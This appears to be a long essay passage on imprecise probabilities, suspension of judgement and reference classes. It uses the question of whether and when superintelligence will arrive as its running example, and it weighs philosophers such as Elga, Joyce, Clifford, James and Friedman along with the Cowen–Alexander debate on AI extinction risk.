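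Alexander defends the practice by arguing that nobody has zero knowledge about AI. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. This is a good reason not to answer 50%, but it doesn't settle which number to choose instead, and superintelligence seems more like the stranger's bag than the births of 1984.

### A range of credences

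One response is to use an imprecise credence, a state of confidence represented by a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. A person might give 10% to 80% for toothpaste. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all defended versions of this idea. Levi thought that someone could judge quite clearly that an exact probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Joyce held that incomplete evidence should appear in the spread of a person's probabilities rather than in the value of any one of them. On this view, better reasoning or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't determine a single number.

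Philosophers often picture the set as a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to everything, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the person knows a coin is fair, every member gives heads 50%, but if they know nothing about the coin, the members' probabilities for heads might cover the whole range from 0% to 100%.

The committee contains more information than the range. A member who gives heads a probability of 0.3 must give tails 0.7, although the range for both is 0 to 1. Every member must also think superintelligence is at least as likely to arrive at some time as it is to arrive this century, even if the two ranges overlap almost completely.

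A range also lets you be undecided between two bets without thinking them equally good. If you value them equally, adding a dollar to one prize should make you prefer that bet. But if you are undecided because your committee disagrees, the extra dollar may not make you prefer it.

The common choices among Ellsberg's bets make sense on this view. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, and the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by the least favourable committee member values bet I at 1/3 of the prize, bet II at 0, bet III at 1/3 and bet IV at 2/3. They therefore choose I over II and IV over III, as many people do.

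The width of the range doesn't always measure how little someone knows. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses tell you about a coin, and one says it strongly favours heads while the other says it strongly favours tails. You have more evidence than before they spoke, but a wide range would still be reasonable.

### Learning from nothing

A range is only useful if it narrows as evidence comes in. Walley worked out a rule for repeated cases, such as tosses of a coin. After k successes in n trials, the probability of another success runs

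from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

where s is a fixed number that determines how quickly the range narrows. With s = 2, the range changes like this:

| Successes | Trials | Range for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.94 to 1 |

If only 15 of the 30 trials had succeeded, the range would be 0.47 to 0.53. Its width is s/(n + s), so for a given s it depends on the number of trials and not on their outcomes.

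The rule comes from a committee whose members all use beta distributions with a + b = 2. They disagree about the bias they expect, but they all give their prior the same weight against new evidence. After three successes, a member who started with Beta(1,1) has a probability of 0.80, the midpoint of the committee's range of 0.60 to 1.

A committee with every possible starting view would assume even less, but it would never learn anything, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. One member would start with Beta(1, 1,000,000) and still think success almost impossible after 30 successes in a row. A thousand successes would shift that member slightly, but another would have started with Beta(1, 1,000,000,000). However long the run of successes, the committee's range would stay at 0 to 1.

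Walley accepted the result and thought complete ignorance too trivial a state to be of much practical use. His starting range assumes almost nothing before the first trial, but it can still lead to sensible conclusions. Joyce similarly thought that a person can't learn from data without some earlier view of what the data would show. These answers are reasonable, but they bring back part of the problem that ranges were meant to solve, because someone has to choose s. After three successes, the lower end of the range is 0.75 if s = 1, 0.60 if s = 2, and only 0.23 if s = 10. For superintelligence, no earlier trials exist, so the formula gives a range of 0 to 1, and anyone who wants a narrower one would need another kind of evidence.

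### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that imprecise credences can respond to evidence in an even stranger way. In his example, White chooses a claim, X, about which you know nothing, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. White knows whether X is true. He paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

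Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. You now know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Your credence in heads must therefore equal your credence in X, so it now runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

White objects that seeing a sentence you know nothing about on a coin doesn't seem to tell you anything about which way the coin landed. Your credence in heads would also have spread from 0.5 to the whole range if "not X" had been facing up, so you knew before the toss that this would happen. If so, White argues, you should have had the wide range all along, which seems absurd for a fair coin.

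Joyce replies that people with precise credences also change their minds about the coin. Someone who was 90% confident in X becomes 90% confident of heads when "X" lands facing up, and someone who was 10% confident becomes 10% confident. The word on the coin is irrelevant only to a person whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. If you know nothing about X, you have no reason to think your credence is exactly 0.5.

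The other part of the reply is that seeing "X" and seeing "not X" would leave you in different states, even though the range is the same. If you later learn that X is true, you become certain that the coin landed heads if "X" was facing up, or tails if "not X" was. Each committee member also follows the rule White has in mind, that a present credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later. After seeing the coin, a member whose credence in X is x will have a credence in heads of x or 1 − x, each with a probability of 0.5, and these average 0.5.

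Joyce's reply explains why the range widens, and I think it successfully defends each committee member. It also shows that the range's width can't be the general measure of the weight of evidence that some writers on Keynes have hoped for. You know more after the toss than before, yet your range is as wide as it could be.

### Elga's two bets

Elga asks how anyone with a range should act. His example concerns a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You care only about money, and you know in advance that you will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

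| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Refusing both gains nothing, so Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do it.

A person with a precise credence would never refuse both bets. Bet A has a positive expected value if their credence in H is below 60%, and bet B has one if it is above 40%, so at least one of the bets always looks good. Suppose instead that your credence runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If you may therefore accept or refuse each bet, as seems natural, you may refuse both and miss the certain $5 from taking both.

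Elga considers several ways out. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you, and Elga asks why anyone who objects to an exact probability should accept an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows your range to between 60% and 80%, so you then accept bet B. Your opinion about the rain would then change because of something you did, which Elga compares to becoming confident of rain because you put on a poncho.

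You could also leave your range alone and plan to accept bet B if you refuse bet A. Elga replies by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting bet B would have the same consequences for her whether or not she has already refused bet A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't affect her choice. For the same reason, Elga rejects the idea that each refusal is rational but refusing both isn't. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities, though he doesn't say that everyone with the same evidence must have the same ones.

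Other philosophers soon found a gap in this argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that it fails against at least one rule, choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value. Under this rule, someone whose range for H is 0 to 1 can see that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. If they refuse bet A, they will refuse bet B too and get nothing. So they accept both.

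The rule has a drawback, as White's coin shows. Suppose White has tossed the coin but hasn't yet let you see it, and offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Every committee member gives heads 50%, so the bet is worth $2.50. If you look at the coin first, your range for heads becomes 0 to 1, the worst case becomes a loss of $10, and you refuse the bet. So you would pay up to $2.50 not to look. People with precise credences never have a reason to pay to avoid information in a case like this.

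Some philosophers reject Elga's premise. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that he assumes too much about what rationality requires and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler also finds Elga's case incomplete in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) and treats our mixed reactions to choices made in sequence as evidence for imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that Elga's argument might prove too much. People who can't rank two careers or two friendships can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, and we don't usually conclude that every pair of goods must have an exact exchange rate.

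Elga is surely right that someone who sees both bets coming should not refuse both. A committee can agree with him, since every member values the pair at exactly $5. A person who considers the two bets together therefore has no reason to hesitate. The difficulty arises only if they must choose one bet at a time and can't rely on what they decided earlier, which is a problem about keeping to plans as much as about credences.

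### Scoring a range

Ranges are also hard to score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as with the Brier score, forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule giving each imprecise forecast a single numerical score can be strictly proper.

We can see why by trying to extend the Brier score, which gives a forecast of 50% a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose we also set a fixed penalty for answering "anywhere from 0 to 100%". If it is above 0.25, say 0.36, people with that range will do better to say 50%, so the rule discourages them from being honest. If it is below 0.25, say 0.16, people whose credence is 50% will do better by pretending to have the range. If it is exactly 0.25, the two answers get the same penalty and nobody has a reason to prefer the honest one.

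Making the penalty depend on the outcome doesn't help. For any pair of penalties, either some exact forecast does at least as well under both outcomes, or some people with exact credences do better by reporting the range.

This matters even for forecasts that nobody will ever score, because Joyce's accuracy argument for the rules of probability also relies on such scores. Joyce defends imprecise credences as well, and in *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that the two views can't both be right. They suggest a requirement weaker than strict propriety that a score for imprecise credences can meet.

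*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) instead brings in the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a range can't choose between reports alone, because the report expected to score best depends on which probability in the range is used. The paper argues that the user should say how to settle such conflicts, for example by looking at the worst case, which can give the forecaster a reason to report the range honestly. This is workable for a government that commissions forecasts, but it makes the right score for a range depend on what someone intends to do with it.

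### DiGiovanni's case against exact numbers

Anthony DiGiovanni has recently applied these ideas to people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including people in the far future. To compare two projects, they need to estimate effects that nobody has thought of yet. Work on controlling AI, for instance, might prevent a disaster, or it might harm digital minds that could one day exist. DiGiovanni argues that there are reasons on both sides and our evidence doesn't determine exactly how to weigh them, so any exact figure would be arbitrary.

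One reply is that we could weight the numbers in a range by how plausible they seem and take an average. If someone thinks 20% and 80% equally plausible, the average is 50%. DiGiovanni answers that we have no reason to choose any exact set of weights. Critics can likewise ask why a range should begin at 10% instead of 9%. DiGiovanni agrees that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, but regards this as unavoidable vagueness in describing an opinion, whereas choosing one number adds something that the evidence doesn't support.

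The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a more practical reason for stopping at ranges instead of using ranges of ranges. A model of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. On that view, an exact number will often be good enough too.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, points out that nobody gives the chance of rain as 0.50496847, so most people already accept some imprecision and the real disagreement is about how much. This is persuasive about actual people, but it doesn't answer Elga, who was describing perfectly rational people and could say that we round our numbers because our minds are limited.

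Supporters of exact numbers also cite forecasting results. Alexander points to studies in which the last digit of a superforecaster's estimate carried information, so events given a 23% chance happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%. DiGiovanni accepts that people can be this precise about familiar subjects, but thinks this tells us little about the far future, where they get almost no feedback and have often discovered that something they thought helpful was harmful. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) add in *Winning isn't enough* that good performance can't settle whether to use exact numbers in general, because a very wide variety of beliefs would count as rational by that standard. People also need principles, such as a preference for simpler explanations, and those principles need not lead to an exact number.

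People still use Elga's argument against this position. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, summarises his paper and cites it as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's conclusion. DiGiovanni replies that people who can't rank two options are free to choose whichever one avoids a sure loss.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects on different grounds, arguing that DiGiovanni is much too quick to treat our long-term effects as a question nobody could reasonably judge, however carefully they investigated, rather than one that hasn't been answered yet. DiGiovanni's claim is about our present evidence, so it doesn't strictly rule out later progress. But the objection is a useful warning against making a range as wide as possible just because a subject is difficult.

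How wide the range should be depends on the question. Existing AI systems, trends in their abilities and arguments about what remains to be done all provide evidence about whether somebody will build superintelligence this century, so a range of 0 to 1 would ignore available evidence. Evidence about whether building it would be good or bad for everyone who will ever live is much harder to find, so DiGiovanni's case for a very wide range is considerably stronger there.

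## Is it reasonable to hold no position at all?

Someone who gives superintelligence a probability of 10% to 80% this century has at least partly answered the question. Another response to thin evidence is to leave the question open for now, which is different from answering "no". The argument for doing this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person should hold a position on a question only if they have adequate evidence about it.
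2. On some questions, such as whether superintelligence is feasible, a person's evidence is not adequate.
3. That person should therefore not yet hold a position on those questions, for or against.

The conclusion follows if "adequate" means the same thing in both premises. The argument counts equally against someone who calls superintelligence impossible after one bad experience with a chatbot and someone who thinks it inevitable after one good demonstration. An AI researcher and a person who only reads headlines have different evidence, so the argument may apply to one and not the other.

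### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known defence of the first premise is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician William Clifford. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The shipowner suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and would blame him just as much if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on his evidence. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised version of evidentialism, roughly the view that people should believe what their evidence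 supports.

One could object that the owner's mistake was sending the ship out, since he could have believed it was sound and still ordered an inspection. Clifford agrees that he should have ordered one, but thinks people who already believe one side can't investigate as fairly as people in real doubt. He adds that people store up beliefs to guide later actions, and that each belief makes it easier to accept others like it. His reasons therefore apply better to positions, which people later reason from, than to passing guesses.

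Clifford's rule is less strict than it sounds. He says that a busy man who has no time to study difficult questions "should have no time to believe," but he lets people take someone's word if they have good reason to think the speaker is honest and knows the subject. He also lets them believe things that nobody can inspect. Scientists knew that glowing hydrogen gives off certain bright lines of light, and they found the same lines in sunlight. Clifford thought they were right to conclude that the sun contains hydrogen, because they only had to assume that hydrogen behaves the same way there as it does on Earth.

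So a claim can have adequate support even if no one can check it directly. To reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, someone would need good reason to think that what is true of today's AI will stay true of far more capable systems. When people have no such reason, Clifford allows them only hypotheses that help them ask better questions.

### James on choices that cannot wait

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He thought no evidence could show which aim matters more, and that Clifford's rule therefore expressed a fear of being fooled.

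We can put this disagreement into numbers. Suppose a true belief earns one point, a false belief costs c points, and suspending judgement scores zero. Believing a claim then has a positive expected score if the person's credence in it is above

c/(1 + c)

If the penalty for an error is one point, the threshold for belief is 50%. Someone with a credence of 17% that people will build superintelligence by 2100 should then believe that people won't, since their credence in that is 83%. If the penalty is nine points, the threshold is 90% and the same person should suspend judgement. James would choose a smaller penalty than Clifford, and we can't tell from the evidence about AI which of them is right.

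James lets people choose what to believe only when the evidence can't settle the question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both answers seem like real possibilities to the person, and forced if the person can't avoid choosing. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella isn't forced, because you can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high and the person may never get another chance, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. In such cases, James argues, to say "Do not decide, but leave the question open" is itself a decision, with the same risk of missing the truth as answering either way.

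James's main example is religion. If religion is true and believers are better off for believing it, someone who waits for proof loses that benefit just as surely as someone who rejects religion. He compares the person who waits to a man who never proposes to a woman because he can't be certain she will turn out to be an angel.

The feasibility of superintelligence is a live question for many people, and it may well be momentous. Whether it is forced depends on the wording. James says that nobody has to call a theory true or false, but that everyone must either accept a truth or go without it. Every question is forced in the second sense, so what matters is what people lose by going without the belief. Here they seem to lose very little, because they can prepare for superintelligence without believing that it will come. James himself thought that scientific questions could almost always wait.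 He said that having a theory of the newly discovered X-rays made no difference to most people, and that they should keep weighing the reasons on both sides. On this question he is much closer to Clifford than their famous quarrel suggests.

James also argues that confidence can help make something true. A few robbers can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone, but if the passengers trusted one another to join in, nobody would even try. An engineering team's confidence may similarly help it succeed. This might give AI researchers a practical reason to believe that they will build superintelligence, but it can't support the claim that superintelligence is feasible, because confidence doesn't affect whether a machine is possible.

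Philosophers still disagree about the first premise, Clifford's rule, so a strict follower may have to suspend judgement on the rule itself. This is awkward for anyone who holds that the rule applies "always, everywhere", but it matters less to someone who follows it as a working policy because it seems to prevent more mistakes than it causes.

### Suspension is not a credence of one half

Under the points system, suspending judgement looks like having a middling credence, between 10% and 90% if an error loses nine points. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that it is something else. She starts by showing, in *Suspended Judgment* (2013), that suspending judgement takes more than having no belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it.

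A person can think about a question, form no belief about the answer, and still not have suspended judgement. Friedman asks whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that they have no evidence and suspends judgement. Another starts to think about it, but then the plumber calls and they forget the question. The second reader also has no belief about the answer, but hasn't suspended judgement. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a roughly neutral opinion about a question.

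Thin evidence explains why someone shouldn't believe either answer, but not why they should go further and suspend judgement. Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* that suspending judgement is part of inquiry, because it keeps the question among those the person wants to answer. They don't have to actively look for evidence, but they do have to be open to information that would help answer it.

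This account suits someone who has no position on superintelligence yet, since new evidence keeps arriving, but it is less suited to questions that nobody can ever answer. The blog post *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* (2011) quotes Richard Dawkins's distinction between temporary agnosticism, for questions that have an answer we can't yet reach, and permanent agnosticism, for questions that evidence could never settle. A permanent agnostic seems to have suspended judgement, but it's hard to see what they are still trying to find out.

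Suspending belief is not the same as having a credence of exactly 0.5. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, Del Rio (2022) imagines a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. Your credence that your ticket will win should be slightly above 0.5, but it would be odd to believe that it will.

Friedman has another argument, which del Rio also sets out, against treating suspension as any middling range of credences. Take ten unrelated claims about which you have no evidence, and suppose that you give each a credence of 0.5. Your credence that all ten are true should be

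(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

and your credence that at least one is true should be 1,023/1,024. But if you have no evidence about any of the ten claims, you don't seem to have any about whether they are all true, so you may suspend judgement about that too. With enough claims, these credences get as close to 0 and 1 as you like, and no range that stops short of 0 and 1 will include them all. A range from 1/3 to 2/3 already fails with two claims, since the credence that both are true is 1/4.

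Many people would say that the ten claims aren't all true, just as they would say that a particular raffle ticket will lose. Del Rio thinks it is reasonable to believe that a given ticket in a fair million-ticket raffle will lose. But the argument only requires that suspending judgment be permissible, and the raffle player knows how many tickets there are, while the person with ten claims chose 0.5 for each because they had nothing better to go on. In Keynes's terms, the player's evidence has much more weight.

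We could widen the range to include every credence between 0 and 1, but then people could believe only what they were certain of. Del Rio objects that when someone reminds him that a thief might have taken his car, he still believes he knows where it is parked.

If suspending judgement isn't the same as having a particular credence, a person can do both at once. Friedman says that someone who suspends judgement may still favour one side. A juror might be 85% confident that the defendant is guilty after hearing the prosecution, and still keep the question open until the defence has finished. *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* uses a stricter definition, which counts people as agnostic only when they can't give even a vague credence. That may fit someone whose credence range is 0 to 1, but it excludes the juror, who has a credence of 85%.

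This resolves part of the disagreement over superintelligence. A person can say "17% by 2100" to those who want a number and still hold no position on whether it will happen. Someone undecided at 17% has a reason to keep making plans that depend on superintelligence, while someone who has settled on "no" can stop.

### What actions reveal

Some critics think that people who claim to have no position reveal one whenever they act. Ramsey measured credences by what people would do, and James wrote in a footnote that belief is measured by action.

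Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, and nothing otherwise. If only money matters, the preparations are worth buying when the probability of superintelligence by then is above 10%. Ministers who refuse seem to be treating the probability as lower than that, even if they say they hold no position.

This shows less than it seems to. The ministers may refuse because they doubt that the preparations would work. If they do buy them, we learn only that they are acting as if the probability is above 10%, as someone at 17% or 95% would. The same ministers might keep the state pension scheme open, because closing it in the expectation that superintelligence will soon make everyone rich would make sense only if they were nearly certain. They would then be acting as if superintelligence is coming in one case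 but not in the other, and a credence of 17% explains both decisions while a plain "yes" or "no" does not.

People often act on things they don't believe. A family that insures its house against fire doesn't believe the house will burn down. Even Clifford thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when their evidence doesn't justify a belief, partly because they get better evidence by acting and seeing what happens.

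The objection therefore works against someone who refuses to have any credence, since they must still decide what to do, but it doesn't show that they need a position.

### Ignorance and the status quo

A second objection is that nobody is completely ignorant about superintelligence. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (Del Rio, 2022) describes two people who might both say they have no evidence. Philo has a mystery ticket and doesn't even know whether it is for a lottery. Sophie knows that hers is one of infinitely many tickets in a lottery with a single winner. Neither has any evidence that favours their own ticket, but only Sophie knows what the possibilities are. Even Philo presumably knows that most pieces of paper don't win prizes, and Del Rio notes that some people will doubt whether anyone can have no evidence at all.

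People who have used current AI systems know much more about superintelligence than Philo knows about his ticket. But their evidence can still be inadequate, which is all the second premise requires. Partial evidence can support a precise or imprecise credence without being enough for a position. The objection does count against someone who says "nobody knows" to avoid looking at the existing evidence.

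Someone who stops looking for evidence has a weaker case for holding no position. Friedman imagines a man who has long been agnostic about whether Martians exist. NASA then announces evidence that they do. He accepts that it is compelling, but he may be slow to give up his agnosticism because so much else in his thinking depends on it. People who say they have no position "yet" should be able to name evidence that would lead them to take one.

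A more serious worry is that holding "no position" can hide a preference for leaving things as they are. Suppose Clifford's shipowner had honestly suspended judgement about his ship and then let it sail on schedule. The passengers would still have drowned. Suspending judgement gave him no reason to prefer sailing to an inspection, but the ship would sail if he did nothing.

Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. As he tells it, people worried early in the coronavirus pandemic that the virus could spread between humans. Doctors found that nobody had studied the question and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did. There was no evidence against it either, but they treated "it doesn't spread" as a default that needed no evidence, and opposed quarantines on that basis.

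People on either side of an argument about AI can make the same mistake. A developer might argue that work should continue because nobody knows what will happen, and a campaigner might argue that it should stop for the same reason. Ignorance doesn't support either policy without some further reason, such as the harm delay would cause or the difficulty of undoing a mistake.

### Cowen and Alexander

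Alexander's coronavirus example comes from a dispute with the economist Tyler Cowen over whether AI might destroy humanity. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen accepted that AI would transform society but thought nobody could predict how. When printing began, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring, which he thought included the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.

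Cowen also distrusts long arguments for disaster. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch, because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a complicated society might adapt. He still supports research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. But he concludes that society should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

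Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would know almost nothing about what it might do, but that would hardly be a reason to assume we were safe.

Alexander then looks for an argument that would let Cowen infer safety from ignorance. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone. But neither alien starships nor AI more intelligent than humans has a track record, and people can choose past cases that make either one look safe or deadly. Another argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability must be about 1%. Alexander replies that the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and that anyone could make the starship seem safer by inventing more of them,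 such as aliens who have come to give us gingerbread. The last argument is that a danger should be given zero probability until someone proves it, which was the doctors' mistake.

Unlikely scenarios can also add up. If there are a hundred possible futures with a probability of 1% each, and thirty of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 30%, which is close to Alexander's estimate of 33%.

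Cowen's distrust of long arguments is reasonable, but it has limits. He jokes about nine-part arguments for AI catastrophe. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 39% chance. At 70% for each step, it has a 4% chance. So a long argument may deserve much less confidence than its supporters give it and still have too high a chance of being right to ignore.

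Cowen has a better defence in a passage that Alexander doesn't discuss in his reply. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the long period of stability most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, and that a country that holds back from AI may face the same upheaval without the benefits, or with China in the lead. On this reading, Cowen favours going ahead because AI has likely benefits and we know just as little about what would happen if we held back, not because he infers from our ignorance that AI is safe.

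This argument avoids the fallacy, but it isn't very agnostic. Cowen expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thinks AI could help with other threats to humanity, and doubts that countries could agree to slow down. These are claims about how AI will affect the world or how the world will respond. If nobody can foresee such things, Cowen should be less sure of them too. Without them, he has little reason to prefer going ahead to slowing down.

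Alexander's case is also weak where he again assigns 50% to anything about which someone is totally uncertain, which has the same problem as the cube factory. He is more persuasive when he points out that Cowen calls extinction "a distant possibility" without saying whether he means 33%, 5% or 1%. Going ahead may be sensible at 1% and reckless at 33%, so anyone who recommends going ahead needs at least a rough figure and reasons for it. Alexander should give reasons for his 33% too, but in this post he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

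Neither Cowen nor Alexander needs a settled answer on whether AI will kill everyone. Cowen can hold no position on extinction and still think it likely enough to justify funding alignment research, which he has done. Alexander puts the chance at 33%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive, but he still treats the danger as urgent.

### Enough evidence for what?

The argument for holding no position depends on what counts as "adequate" evidence. Evidence may be enough to act on, but not enough to believe a claim, assert it to others, or stop inquiring.

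Acting often requires the least evidence. The ministers needed only a 10% probability to justify their preparations, and a cheaper precaution could be worth taking at 1%. If "adequate" meant "enough to act on", many people would already have adequate evidence about superintelligence, so the second premise would often be false.

Belief usually requires more, and how much more depends partly on how bad it is to be wrong. A high probability may not be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether someone should believe that a particular raffle ticket will lose, even when its chance of losing is 999,999 in a million.

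Asserting a claim arguably requires even more, because listeners may rely on it without knowing how little evidence supports it. Few people would tell a friend "your ticket will lose" before a lottery draw, though they might well say that it almost certainly will. A reader's comment on *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* quotes Thomas Huxley, who coined the word "agnostic", as holding that people shouldn't say they know or believe something unless they have scientific grounds for it. Someone who follows this rule can still say that their credence in superintelligence is 17%, because they are reporting their own uncertainty.

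Deciding when to stop investigating is different because it depends on what a person could still learn. Alexander has very little evidence about whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, but he can reasonably drop the question because further research is very unlikely to change what anyone should do.

Further research might greatly change an estimate of the chance of superintelligence. In the earlier example, two people both give it a 17% chance by 2100. One expects next year's research to change that figure very little, while the other sees a one in four chance that it will rise to 50% and otherwise expects it to fall to 6%. Suppose each must decide whether to buy the ministers' preparations. Buying now has an expected gain of 0.17 × $10 billion − $1 billion, or $0.7 billion, for both.

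The first person already knows enough to decide and gains nothing by waiting, because they will buy the preparations whatever the research finds. The second person will buy them next year only if the probability rises to 50%, which would make the expected gain $4 billion. The chance of that is one in four, so waiting is worth $1 billion to them today. They should wait if a year's delay costs less than $0.3 billion.

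## What could support a probability for something that has never happened?

The ministers' decision depended on whether superintelligence by 2100 was more than 10% likely. If a forecaster told them 17%, they would want to know how the forecaster arrived at that number before spending $1 billion because of it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe three ways to convince someone who doubts a probability. Forecasters can count past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask others to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe rest only on judgement. They object to using these estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

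### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. The estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which records the insurer uses, which is good enough for setting a price. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left, but they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. People have compared AI catastrophe with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

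A theory can support a probability when there are no past cases to count. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and smashes them one after another. If he has broken three and found nothing, the chance that the jewel is in the next one is one in three. Calculating this doesn't require statistics about past thefts, but it does assume that the jewel is in one of the busts and that all of them are equally likely to contain it.

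Forecasters without past cases or a theory can still report how confident they feel, but the resulting number can be far wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows almost nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

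Narayanan and Kapoor cite the written explanations from a large 2022 forecasting tournament as evidence that AI forecasters are mostly doing what Ed did. Few forecasters used quantitative models. Some speculated that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

### Which past cases?

Finding past cases is only half of the problem, because someone also has to choose the reference class. Suppose we treat each year as one attempt to build superintelligence, and begin, as with the unknown coin, by regarding every possible yearly chance as equally likely. After n years without success, the probability of success within the next m years is

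m/(n + m + 1)

From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years. The result depends almost entirely on when we start counting failures:

| Start of the count | Years without success | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 | 6 | 91% |
| The beginning of AI research | about 70 | 51% |
| The beginning of farming | about 10,000 | 0.7% |

The middle row may be the most natural choice, since nobody was trying to build superintelligence before then. Researchers now have far more money and computing power than in the 1950s, which is a reason to give recent years more weight, but we can't settle how much more by counting.

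Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as frequency. If probability comes from dividing the future into equally possible outcomes, the answer depends on how we divide it, as with the cube factory. If it is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, as Keynes thought, it depends on how we describe the evidence. If it is a physical tendency, as Popper thought, we have to decide which features of the situation produce the tendency.

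People who think of probabilities as credences can avoid the reference class problem by accepting every coherent opinion. Hájek replies that this leaves it unclear why anyone should let such probabilities guide them. Once we require a credence to fit the evidence, we have to decide which evidence is relevant, and the problem returns.

Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On his view, we should ask how likely John Smith is to live to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis, rather than just how likely he is to live to 61. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that two mortality tables could still give different probabilities for the same description. Hájek accepts that people must still decide which conditional probability to act on.

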